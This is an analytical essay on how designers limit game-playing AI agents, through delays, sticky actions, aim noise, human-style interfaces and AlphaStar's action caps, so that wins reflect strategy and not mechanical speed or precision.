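An agent can keep mechanical advantages other than fast reactions under a delay, such as perfect timing, OpenAI Five's breadth of attention and Sophy's exact measurements. It also keeps the advantage of better decisions, such as Sophy's lines through corners or the Quake agents' attention to the flags. A win under a delay is therefore good evidence that the agent didn't depend on superhuman reflexes, but it could still have depended on superhuman aim. Jaderberg and colleagues tested slower reactions and worse accuracy separately. To find out how well their agents would do on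 judgement alone, they would have had to train them under both limits at once.

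## Random noise added to actions and aim

A delay makes an agent react later but leaves its inputs as precise as before, so designers add random errors to its button presses or aim to make them less precise. Noise in button presses is mainly meant to stop an agent from winning with a memorized sequence of inputs. Noise in aim is supposed to stop it from hitting targets more reliably than any human could. Neither kind of noise does much to limit an agent that can see its errors and correct them quickly.

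### Memorized games

The Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, had no source of randomness. Researchers train agents on its games through the Arcade Learning Environment, which connects the agents to an emulator. In almost every game, the same inputs always produce the same result, so an agent can get a high score by finding one good sequence of inputs and repeating it without looking at the screen.

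*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that exploits games with no randomness. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, along with the score each branch led to. Since nothing is random, it only needs to try a branch once to learn its score. The Brute follows the best branch so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The idea is simple enough that people reinvent it. *Frog Soup* (2025), a study of agents for the game Frogger, describes a search program that turned out to use the same technique.

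The first common remedy was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, from 0 to 30, at the start of each game. These "no-ops" defeat a single memorized sequence, but the rest of the game stays deterministic. There are only 31 possible starts, so a program could memorize a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that no-ops have no effect in some games, such as Freeway.

They proposed *sticky actions* instead. In every frame, the game may ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one. If the agent chooses a_t, the game carries out

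A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς, or A_{t−1} with probability ς

The usual value of ς is 0.25. If the agent keeps asking for a new action, the chance that the action starts exactly k frames late is ς^k (1 − ς). It starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19% and two frames late in 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds. This is enough to spoil a routine that needs frame-perfect timing, but the agent's timing is probably still steadier than a person's.

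Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning agents for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The learning agents were DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen image, and Sarsa, an older method that here used hand-designed features.

| Game | Brute: no noise | Brute: sticky | Sarsa: no noise | Sarsa: sticky | DQN: no noise | DQN: sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
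| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Adding noise cut the Brute's score by more than 60% in every game, even though this version estimated probabilities and could in principle allow for the noise. It fell to last of the three agents in every game, including Asterix and Space Invaders, where it had been the best without noise. Sarsa lost almost a fifth of its score in two games, so the noise also did some harm to agents that don't memorize.

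Sticky actions are now the default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. The foundation also offers a set of the games, labeled v4, in which the probability of repeating the previous action is zero. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set the agent played.

### Why it helps to watch the screen

If a routine needs n changes of input, each on an exact frame, it succeeds under sticky actions with probability 0.75^n. If each change can also come one frame late, the probability is (1 − 0.25²)^n, or 0.9375^n.

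| Changes of input | All exactly on time | Each at most one frame late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 72% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 28% |
| 50 | 0.00006% | 4% |

If each input has a 75% chance of working, an agent that blindly replays a memorized routine is likely to fail over a long sequence because it can't correct errors. An agent that can detect a failed input and safely retry it always finishes, needing an average of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, tries per input. A sequence of 20 inputs then takes about 27 tries, which makes the agent a third slower than it would be without noise.

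The noise affects most Atari agents even less, because they use frame skip, which holds each action for four frames. A new action has only a 0.4% chance of not starting within those four frames.

The type of noise also affects whether an agent can correct an error. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and loses a life if it hops over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before the character lands at the edge, and the switch will very likely take effect in time. With a random delay, the agent cannot stop the old command until the delay has passed. Noise that replaces the agent's action with a random one could send the character off the edge even if the agent made no mistake.

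Noise can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to memorization. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human baseline with sticky actions, but it did worse than without them. According to the paper, this was because part of the agent learned from records of its actions, and sticky actions made those records wrong. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested an agent that seeks out events it can't predict. On Montezuma's Revenge, it stopped exploring almost at once when the researchers turned on sticky actions, presumably because the noise was unpredictable. A modified version, designed for random environments, explored most of the rooms. Noise may also lower scores without changing how agents rank. In *Dopamine* (2018), sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

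### The Go-Explore dispute

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must often take hundreds of exact actions between rewards. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, November 2018) announced an average score of over 400,000, compared with a previous best of 11,347.

Go-Explore worked in two phases. In the first, which had no noise, the program kept an archive of places it had reached, restored a saved game at one of them, took random actions from there, and saved any new places it found. Its best routes were fixed sequences of inputs, like the Brute's. In the second, a neural network learned to do at least as well as those routes in games with random no-ops. It started near the end of a route, and once it could finish from there, training moved the starting point further back.

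Irpan (2018) raised two objections the next day. The first was that Go-Explore had been tested only with no-ops, while the algorithms it was compared with had been tested with sticky actions. He thought this would be easy to fix. His larger concern was that Go-Explore's first phase needed either a game without noise or the ability to restore saved games, and the other algorithms had used neither. A solution found without noise might be impossible to carry out with it. He gave the example of an archery game with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wider one worth 50. Without wind, an agent learns to aim at the tiny one. The second phase then has to teach it to make that shot in a gale, which no agent could do reliably.

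Lehman and colleagues answered the first objection with new tests. For Montezuma's Revenge, the table gives the better of their two versions.

| Noise | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| No-ops only | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Sticky actions added after training | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Second phase repeated with sticky actions | 281,264 | 20,527 |

Adding the noise after training cut the scores by more than three-quarters. Repeating the second phase with sticky actions recovered most of the loss on Montezuma's Revenge and nearly all of it on Pitfall, so the middle row badly underestimates how well the method could perform under noise.

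In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) answered the second objection by distinguishing two kinds of problem. In the first, a robot trains in a simulator and must cope with noise when it is used, but it doesn't matter whether the simulator was noisy. In the second, a robot has to learn in the real world and faces noise throughout. They wanted a separate benchmark for each kind and limited all their claims to the first.

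The 2019 paper also concedes Irpan's point with its own example, the "busy-highway problem". An agent has to cross a highway and can either run through the traffic or take a longer route over a bridge. Without noise, the cars come at the same moments every time, so the agent finds a gap and keeps the shorter route, which later training can't make safe. This seems to have been rare in practice. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues report in *First return, then explore* (2020) that lucky, unrepeatable routes weren't a major obstacle in their experiments.

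However, the noiseless phase turned up a bug. A sequence of actions in Montezuma's Revenge holds the character in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The best route used this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, and the researchers had to remove those routes before the second phase. Noise might have made the bug harder to trigger, but they didn't test that.

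The 2020 paper added noise throughout training. Instead of restoring a saved game, the agent had to learn to walk back to each place in its archive. It averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, well above the human averages of 4,753 and 6,463. I think these scores show that the approach can work without a deterministic game. The version that restored saved games reached 1,731,645 and 102,571, so the saved games may have helped a great deal. The gap might have narrowed with more training, because the agent that walked back was still improving when its run ended.

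Both of those versions received the character's position and room number while exploring. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) compared four agents without such help on ten hard games with sticky actions, and none scored above zero on Pitfall. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, since Pitfall has only 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms. The paper's own agent had learned one routine for crossing a deadly puddle and another for jumping over holes, climbing back up each time the character fell in.

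### Errors in aim

For an agent that points at things, the designer can add a random error to the place it chooses. If the error has a bell-shaped distribution with spread σ in each direction, a shot at the center of a round target of radius r hits with probability

1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Irpan's archery game shows how this changes the best plan. Suppose that the tiny bullseye has a radius of 1 and the wide one a radius of 3:

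| Spread of the error | Average points, tiny bullseye | Average points, wide bullseye |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 50 |
| 1 | 39 | 49 |
| 2 | 12 | 34 |

The agent should switch targets once the spread passes about 0.85. Below that, the noise lowers its score but doesn't change what it does.

A fixed error has a serious gap, because it is the same however fast the agent shoots. People are less accurate when they hurry. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Fitts described this trade-off with a formula now called *Fitts's law*. The time a person needs to move to a target is

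T = a + b log₂(2D / W)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants measured from people. If both constants are 100 milliseconds, a target 100 pixels wide and 800 pixels away takes 500 milliseconds. A target half as wide takes 600.

A designer can turn the formula round to get an error that grows with speed. In time T, the agent can reliably hit only a target of width

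W = 2D / 2^((T − a) / b)

With these constants, every 100 milliseconds saved doubles the spread of the clicks. The table compares this rule with a fixed error equal to the rule's error at 400 milliseconds. It uses the 100-pixel target and follows the usual convention that 96% of clicks land within the width W. Every click starts from the same distance.

| Time per click | Chance of a hit, error grows with speed | Hits per second, error grows with speed | Hits per second, fixed error |
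|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 300 ms | 39% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 400 ms | 70% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 500 ms | 96% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 600 ms | 100% | 1.7 | 1.2 |

When the aiming error is fixed, the agent does best by clicking as fast as it can and ignoring the misses. If the error instead grows with speed, the agent does best at just under half a second per click. After AlphaStar's first matches, some StarCraft fans proposed a similar speed-dependent error, under which a click 100 milliseconds after the last one would land somewhere in a wide area and a click after ten seconds would land perfectly.

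If an agent's aiming error is only made proportional to distance, the agent can still aim much faster than a person, because it can correct its misses sooner. One explanation of the logarithm in Fitts's law is that people home in on a target through several corrections, each of which removes most of the remaining error. If every movement misses by 10% of its length, a cursor that starts 800 pixels from the target is 80 pixels off after one movement and 8 pixels off after two, which is close enough. A person who needs 200 milliseconds for each movement takes 400 milliseconds, while an agent that can correct in every frame takes 33 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The designer therefore has to tie the error to the time taken or delay the agent's view of its own cursor, and a complete model of human input would do both.

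### How agents adapt to noisy aim

An agent with poor aim can choose targets that allow more error, try again after a miss, or slow down. Whether these strategies demonstrate the intended skill depends on why they work.

Choosing actions that tolerate imprecise aim usually takes judgement. A StarCraft agent that can't reliably click on one wounded stalker might pull back the whole group, avoid the fight, or build an army that needs less delicate control. Any of these should suit a designer who wants the agent to use strategy. But the agent may also find a command that needs no aim. If the noise applies to points on the screen and the agent can select units by their number in a list, it will do that and stay as precise as before.

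An agent can compensate for aim noise by firing repeatedly when misses carry no penalty. If it hits half the time, it has a 94% chance of at least one hit in four shots, and it may fire all four before a person has fired one. Noise works better when combined with limited ammunition or a rate cap, because each miss then uses up ammunition or time.

An agent can aim more accurately by slowing down, as people do, but it has to judge which shots are worth the extra time. If the error grows with the distance the aim moves, the agent can also shorten the movement by keeping its aim near where an opponent is likely to appear. Good human players of shooting games do this too, and it helps more when the agent is better at predicting what the opponent will do.

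The Quake III accuracy test can't show which of these the agents would have chosen, because the researchers made the agents' aim worse only after they were trained.

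## Making agents use human cameras, screens and controls

Instead of choosing separate limits for speed, reactions and aim, designers can make an agent play through the same view and controls as a person. This can remove many mechanical advantages at once, including some that the designer never thought of. How many it removes depends on how closely the agent's interface copies the human one. In this table, each row keeps the restrictions of the rows above it:

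| What the agent uses | What it can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full game data | See what the rules hide from its side | Watch the whole map at once and give orders by unit number |
| A camera-limited view | See details everywhere at once | Read exact figures for everything in view and give orders without a mouse |
| Screen pixels with virtual keys and mouse | Read figures that the game doesn't display | Move the pointer any distance instantly and never hit the wrong key |
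| A simulated body | Move faster than an arm can | Take in the whole screen and never lose concentration |
| A physical robot at the controls | Receive a perfect image or click electronically | Use motors that are faster and steadier than fingers |

Agents that read the game state are still useful when nobody needs a fair contest. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes Buddy, an agent that tests games for their developers. Buddy mainly reads the game state and sends commands, because developers can easily supply the state. It can also take screenshots, since the state alone often doesn't make clear what is happening on screen.

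### AlphaStar's camera

In its December 2018 matches, AlphaStar received a list of every unit visible to its side, anywhere on the map, and could give orders anywhere. A person sees only one screen of the map in detail, plus a small overview of the rest, and has to keep deciding where to look. DeepMind called this an "economy of attention".

DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar seemed to focus its attention anyway, since it switched context about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. But an agent that gives orders in one place can still watch everywhere else, so it can't miss a raid on its base. Korzekwa adds that the agent didn't need to spend actions looking around. It also made great use of its ability to control units in several parts of the map at once.

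DeepMind then trained two new agents, one with the full view and one with a camera. The camera agent had to choose when and where to move its view, received only on-screen information, and could aim its orders only at places within the view. After seven days of training, it was almost as strong as the full-view agent, with a rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale. But MaNa beat the camera agent in the January 2019 broadcast, using harassing attacks that it handled badly.

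Korzekwa offers three possible explanations for the loss:

- The agent couldn't cope with the extra work of controlling a camera. It seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces. It also had to remember what it could no longer see.
- It hadn't trained for long enough. It had half as much training as the agents that beat MaNa, and about as much as the ones that beat TLO. In DeepMind's internal games, the TLO agents lost to the MaNa agents 94% of the time.
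- All the agents had obvious flaws, and MaNa needed a few games to find one.

Korzekwa suspects that the first two mattered most. But DeepMind's chart rates the agents that beat MaNa at just under 7,000, so the camera agent was apparently no weaker, which weakens the case for short training. The camera agent may have caught up quickly because it trained against opponents that were already strong. However, the ratings came from games between agents, so they don't reflect weaknesses that no other agent exploits. This fits the third explanation, as does Korzekwa's observation that later agents made similar blunders on the public ladder, such as blocking themselves into their own bases. A single game can't settle the question, because an agent good enough to beat MaNa four times out of five would still lose one game in five.

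Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the camera weakened agents trained only by imitation. Against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, the agents won 96% of their games without the camera and 87% with it. The camera more than tripled their losses, and the difference would be about 220 points on the rating scale used in chess. Reinforcement learning may reduce this disadvantage by teaching an agent where to look, which would explain why DeepMind's two agents of January 2019 were so close in strength. Vinyals and colleagues give no such comparison for the finished agents.

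The finished agents all had to use a camera. For an enemy unit outside the camera view, they received only its position, its owner and whether the game was showing it live or as last seen. They couldn't see cloaked units outside the view, and they could place buildings only within it. Moving the camera was also an action. If these moves counted toward the cap of 22 actions per five seconds, 30 moves a minute would have used about a ninth of the agent's allowance.

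People can look around much faster than that in bursts. *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026) describes a video of Faker, widely considered the best League of Legends player ever, switching his camera 20 times in seven seconds, or about 171 times a minute.

TLO noticed that the camera made a difference. When he did several things at once, the agent no longer always caught all of them. But its interface still differed from a person's in several ways, which Vinyals and colleagues list:

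- The agent could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map. People can do this only less flexibly, with "control groups" of units that they have assigned to a key beforehand.
- It could target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person can. Inside the view it was less precise than a person, because it chose from the same grid of 256 by 256 points in both cases.
- It received facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armor upgrades, the time until a unit could attack again, and the presence of units hidden behind others on the screen.

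Mathieu and colleagues judge that this kind of interface doesn't give an agent significantly different information from what a person gets. The attack timers seem to be an exception, because an agent that knows to the frame when an enemy can fire again can step into range between shots.

Vinyals and colleagues thought that the agent didn't exploit these extra abilities in practice, but it did at least play in a way that depended on them. Korzekwa saw no use of control groups in replays of games that people believed they had played against AlphaStar, and he knew of no high-level player who does without them. An agent that can select units freely doesn't need control groups, even if it never gives an order that a person couldn't.

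### Screens, virtual keys and virtual mice

An agent that sees only the screen can't read an enemy's attack timer, because the game doesn't display it. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such an agent, which is built on the language model Gemini and plays many 3D games. It receives 720p video and chooses among 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing, and then through reinforcement learning. On tasks in games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and almost as often as people experienced in those games.

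The human players often ran out of time, since some tasks had limits as short as three seconds. The SIMA Team attributes this to inattention at the start, equipment lag, and difficulty operating the controls as fluidly as the agent. So SIMA 2 had mechanical advantages over people even though it used the same kind of screen, keys and mouse. Its failures came more from poor exploration. It also struggled with combat, where people did much better once they had more time. Because of these differences, the team warns against reading too much into direct comparisons.

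Human controls are also hard for a model to learn. Two versions of Gemini that hadn't trained on gameplay completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks.

Newer agents play Minecraft under similar rules. The agent in *GROW* (2026) sees only frames of 640 by 360 pixels, with no coordinates or other data from the game. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) describes an agent that can press 20 different buttons and acts 20 times a second. It chooses each mouse movement from a fixed set of sizes, so it can't always aim exactly. Unlike a human hand, it moves the mouse by exactly the same amount each time it chooses a given size, so it can learn to allow for the error.

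A virtual mouse also has no weight, and moving it may take no time. In *GTAGym* (2026), an environment for training and testing agents on video-game tasks, each key press has a duration, but the game carries out mouse movements instantly before it advances. The game can also pause while the model computes its next action. An agent can then analyze a still image for any length of time and aim at a target before the target moves. A person needs time to move the mouse that far, as Fitts's law describes. The missing delay matters most in the shooting and sniping tasks, where the mouse is the only control.

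If the game keeps running, slow responses are a problem for today's large models. *GameWorld* (2026), a set of browser games for testing agents, describes direct keyboard and mouse control as the interface closest to human play, but also as highly sensitive to the model's response time.

*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models in League of Legends without pausing the game. The models saw screenshots, controlled the mouse and keyboard, and attempted 36 tasks, such as reaching a certain level, buying an item or killing an enemy. Any opponents were beginner-level bots. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 25% of the tasks, while two experienced human players showed that all 36 were possible. Astra took 7 to 17 seconds on average to respond, depending on how much reasoning it did. In 324 runs, no model killed an enemy champion or helped an ally kill one.

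In one run, Astra received a screenshot of its character in a fight, took 145 seconds to respond, and then clicked on a spot in the battle scene. By the next screenshot, the character had died and returned to its base, and an inactivity warning covered that spot. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash responded faster, in 3 to 5 seconds, but still completed at most 5.6% of the tasks. In one recorded example, it repeatedly clicked on the wrong places in the game's shop.

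According to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*, the Go champion Lee Sedol warned that the proposed League of Legends match against Grok 5 would be extremely dangerous for Faker without limits on Grok, because people react with a delay and AI doesn't. Faker replied that both sides would have the same limit on reaction speed, so judgement and strategic movement would decide the match. A model as slow as Astra wouldn't need that limit, but a smaller, faster model trained for the game might well need it. The SIMA Team, for example, chose a small version of Gemini because a larger one would have been too slow.

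### Human timing and perception

Giving an agent a human screen and keyboard doesn't give it human reactions or eyesight, so designers may have to add these separately. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) adds them to agents in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The aim was to create simulated partners that play enough like people for another agent to practice teamwork with them.

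They put a layer of software, or "wrapper", between the agent and the game. It imposes three delays, each with its own typical length μ, which differs from agent to agent:

| Delay | What it stands for | Range of μ |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Noticing something and deciding what to do | 80–110 ms |
| Motor | Moving the finger | 60–80 ms |
| Recovery | Getting ready for another decision | 120–150 ms |

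Human reaction times have a skewed distribution, with a few responses much slower than the rest. The wrapper imitates this by adding two random numbers:

delay = normal(μ, σ) + exponential(τ)

The normal part varies only slightly around μ. The exponential part is usually small but occasionally large, as when a person's attention lapses. Its average, τ, is 30 milliseconds for the processing and recovery delays, and it adds more than 90 milliseconds about one time in twenty. The wrapper draws new delays whenever the agent starts a new input, but not when it releases a key. Each input lasts at least 80 milliseconds.

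The wrapper also hides small changes in speed and tilt. By Weber's law, people notice a change only if it exceeds a certain proportion of what was there before. The agent therefore goes on seeing the old value until

|present value − last noticed value| ≥ threshold

The agent notices a change in speed only when it reaches a threshold of 7 to 11% of the last noticed value, with a fixed minimum. For tilt, the threshold is about 2.6 to 4.6 degrees when the craft leans heavily. It falls to a half or a quarter of that when the craft is nearly upright, because people judge angles best in that position. The craft is nearly upright for most of a controlled descent. Slow changes add up until the agent notices them.

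Even with this filter, the agent receives the exact rate at which the craft is turning. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that it could use this rate to work out the tilt it isn't supposed to see.

They compared 45 agents with the wrapper, 45 without it, and 20 people who were new to the game, all playing alone. Across 22 features of their play, the distance from the people was 4.1 for the agents with the wrapper and 7.4 for the others. The distance between two random halves of the human group was about 1.2. Four of the features show where the wrapper helped and where it didn't:

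| Feature | People | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses of the side thrusters per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average press of the main engine | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time with no thruster firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |

The wrapper made the agents press keys much more like people, but it also made them leave the thrusters off less often than people do, and it didn't slow their tilt corrections. Their average of 131 milliseconds is shorter than their combined processing and motor delays of 140 to 190 milliseconds. They probably started many corrections before they could have seen the tilt, either by predicting the effect of their own thrusters or by using the unfiltered turning rate.

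Simmons and colleagues then trained agents to control the main engine while a partner with the wrapper controlled the side thrusters. They plan to test these agents with 100 people but have so far tested them only with new simulated partners. With partners unlike those that any of the agents being compared had trained with, their agents did about as well as agents from two other methods that use a varied pool of partners, and better than agents that had learned alongside a single partner.

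They were also the only agents whose average score rose, from 203 to 267, when they switched from the kind of partner they had trained with to other kinds. The rise is less impressive because they had trained with the wrapped partners, and all the agents scored lowest with those. The experiment doesn't show that practice with humanlike partners makes an agent a better teammate for humans.

### Simulated muscles and real robots

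The wrapper delays key presses without simulating the finger that makes them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have built agents with simulated bodies. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes how such an agent sends signals to simulated muscles, based on what it senses of its body and the task. In a framework called User-in-the-Box, the agent relies on simulated sight and a sense of where its limbs are. Another system runs the body inside a virtual-reality application, so the simulated user perceives and controls the same environment as a real user.

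A virtual pointer can jump to its target, but a simulated arm has weight and muscles of limited strength, so a long movement takes time even without a rule to slow it down. According to *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), models of such arms have successfully predicted how people type on a virtual keyboard, point at moving targets and play exercise games in virtual reality.

Even with a simulated human body, an agent rewarded only for hitting the target may learn a movement that is anatomically possible but that no person would choose. Both papers therefore study how to design the reward. Setting up these simulations is also laborious, so *MyoInteract* (2026) offers a framework for doing it faster.

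A physical robot using a real monitor and keyboard would receive an imperfect image and take time to move, and it could miss a key. But engineers can build motors that are faster and steadier than fingers, so a designer would still have to limit them. A robot also can't play faster than real time. It would need 200 years to get as much practice as an AlphaStar agent, so it would have to learn mostly in simulation.

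The rules for Grok 5 reported by International Business Times specify a camera pointed at a monitor and vision no better than 20/20, but they don't mention a robotic hand. The eyesight rule may still leave Grok with an advantage. People have 20/20 vision only at the center of their gaze and see the rest of the screen much less sharply, while a camera that is equally sharp everywhere can read the whole screen at once.

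### Attention and fatigue

Copying the controls reproduces only part of human attention. AlphaStar's camera forced it to choose which part of the map to watch, but within that part it received exact figures for every unit. SIMA 2 saw the same kind of picture as the people who attempted its tasks, but it didn't share their slow starts. Simmons and colleagues' agents have something like lapses of attention, but only because the designers built them into the delays. These lapses come at random, whereas a person is probably more likely to miss something when a lot is happening at once. A model of the body can't supply this pattern either, and *Mind & Motion* (2025) explores combining such models with models of thinking.

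Using a camera, a screen or a virtual keyboard doesn't tire an agent, so it plays its hundredth game in a row as well as its first. Simulated muscles can tire, but this doesn't necessarily handicap the agent. *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models* (2026), for example, estimates fatigue in a simulated user's muscles in order to rearrange a virtual-reality interface and make it less tiring. Fatigue would limit a game-playing agent only if it made the agent's muscles weaker or slower as the game went on.

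StarCraft takes little strength, so its players probably tire mentally before their muscles do. A designer could imitate mental fatigue by gradually lengthening an agent's delays and making long ones more common. Simmons and colleagues use the same distribution of delays throughout, which is reasonable for games that last about ten seconds. It would be less reasonable for a best-of-five match against a professional, who may be noticeably slower by the last game. A designer who only wants to encourage strategy can ignore fatigue, because never tiring doesn't give an agent a substitute for planning.

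## Whether constraints produce strategy or another mechanical advantage

When a designer tightens a speed limit, the agent may learn better plans, or it may find another mechanical advantage, such as more accurate clicks. Its win rate could be the same either way. To tell the two outcomes apart, the designer has to look at how the agent plays:

| After a tighter speed cap | If the agent turns to strategy | If it turns to another mechanical advantage |
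|---|---|---|
| Openings and armies | More varied, and better matched to the opponent | Much the same |
| Investments that pay off late | More common | Much the same |
| Placement and timing of clicks | Much the same | More exact |
| Retraining with clumsier aim | Costs little strength | Costs a lot of strength |

An agent can also do some of both, as happened in the ten-unit example once returns diminished. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which DeepMind varied AlphaStar's cap.

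### AlphaStar under seven limits

Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under seven action limits, ranging from no actions to no limit. Each version played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map and trained for 10 billion steps. At the learning speed they report, that takes a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the finished agents. Each agent played half of its training games against its current self and half against its past versions, mostly the ones it found hardest to beat. The experiment left out the full training league's "exploiters", which are agents that train to find weaknesses in the others.

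The researchers then estimated each version's rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. The opponents included agents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies, such as building flying units early, and 40 early agents from the full league. The normal limit is 22 actions per five seconds, or 264 a minute.

| Limit, compared with normal | Most actions per minute | Rating | Predicted wins against the normal version |
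|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 27% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 42% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 41% |

The last column comes from the paper's rating formula, in which a player rated d points above another wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

The paper also gives an approximation that puts the stronger player's chances about five percentage points higher at gaps of 130 to 150 points.

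Any effect of halving the limit was too small to measure with 11,000 games, which leave a standard error of about 8 points. Tighter limits weakened the agent, as expected. But doubling or removing the limit also weakened it, and left it slightly weaker than cutting the limit to a quarter did. Vinyals and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that the agent may have focused more on refining its micro than on learning diverse strategies.

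The version with 10% of the normal limit is unlikely to have won through speed. It was still rated far above the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which scored 603 and which DeepMind had placed at around human Gold level. One action can direct any set of units exactly, so precision may have helped it as much as good decisions did.

### Why a looser limit can make an agent worse

An agent under a looser limit can still play every way it could under a tighter one, so the loss of strength must come from what it learned. Vinyals and colleagues also found that the normal limit didn't affect the version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation. The cap evidently left enough actions for humanlike play and began to matter only when the agent could find uses for more through reinforcement learning.

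Their explanation depends on how hard it is to discover a new strategy. An agent that has learned to control ground units well will at first do worse if it switches to flying units, because it hasn't learned to use them. Suppose it wins 50% of its games with ground units under the normal limit. Its first attempts with flying units win 45%, but practice would raise this to 65%. The early loss is small, so the agent keeps experimenting and eventually reaches the higher win rate.

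Now suppose that removing the limit lets the agent win 60% of games with ground units through finer control. Its first attempts with flying units still win 45%, though practice could now raise this to 70%. Experimenting with flying units now sacrifices many more wins than it did under the limit, so the agent may stop. If it does, it ends up winning 60% of games, down from 65% under the limit, even though the best available result has risen from 65% to 70%.

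This is plausible, but the experiment's results could have other explanations. All versions trained for the same number of steps. If each step is one decision by the agent, a version that acts more often plays fewer games. It also has to work out which of a longer series of decisions won the game. *TStarBots* (2018) describes an earlier StarCraft II agent that made one decision about every two seconds, partly to reduce a game to between 300 and 1,200 decisions. An agent that acts more often might therefore learn more slowly even if it did not especially favor micro, and it might catch up with more training.

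The choice of opponents may also have favored the version with the normal limit. The test opponents drawn from the full league had trained under that limit, so they were more like the opponents this version had practiced against. The version without a limit had trained against copies of itself, which also had no limit.

Differences between training runs could also account for some of the gap. Playing 11,000 games measures one trained agent's rating precisely, but a second agent trained the same way might have a different rating. The *Reporting Summary*, a checklist published with Vinyals (2019), describes repeated runs for the three races but mentions none for the different limits.

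Even if the researchers' explanation is right, it supports only a modest claim that the limit steered agents toward strategy. Going from no limit to the normal one raised the rating by 148 points, and halving the normal limit raised it no further. Other changes to training had similar or larger effects. Sometimes rewarding AlphaStar for following a summary of a human player's strategy raised the rating from 1,400 to 1,540, and adding exploiters to the league raised it from 1,540 to 1,824. Exploiters punish narrow play, so they might have kept an agent's strategies varied even without a limit.

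### What a rating leaves out

A rating summarizes how often an agent wins but doesn't show how it wins, so it can hide weaknesses. In another of DeepMind's tests, a version that trained only against its current self reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the normal version's. But it had forgotten how to deal with some of its own old strategies. Averaged over training, its win rate against the past version of itself that it handled worst was 46%, compared with 71% for the normal version.

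DeepMind could have checked whether looser action limits made AlphaStar's strategies less diverse. Its strategy summaries recorded the first 20 buildings and units a player made, along with the units and upgrades that appeared later. For the main training run, the researchers tracked which units the agents built and how many of the chosen test strategies the agents could beat. The researchers report neither measure for the different action limits, so any effect on strategic diversity remains a guess.

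The experiment also can't show how much AlphaStar's looser cap helped it against professionals in December 2018. That cap allowed much larger bursts but only slightly more actions per minute, a combination the experiment didn't test. The test opponents were also programs with very precise control, so extra micro may help little against them but a great deal against a person.

### DeepMind's claim and the reply

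In January 2019, DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's ten wins to better "macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than to click rate, reaction time or its view of the map. This phrase includes micro in decision-making, whereas most critics counted it as execution. The two sides could therefore agree about what happened in a fight and still disagree about whether AlphaStar had won it through strategy.

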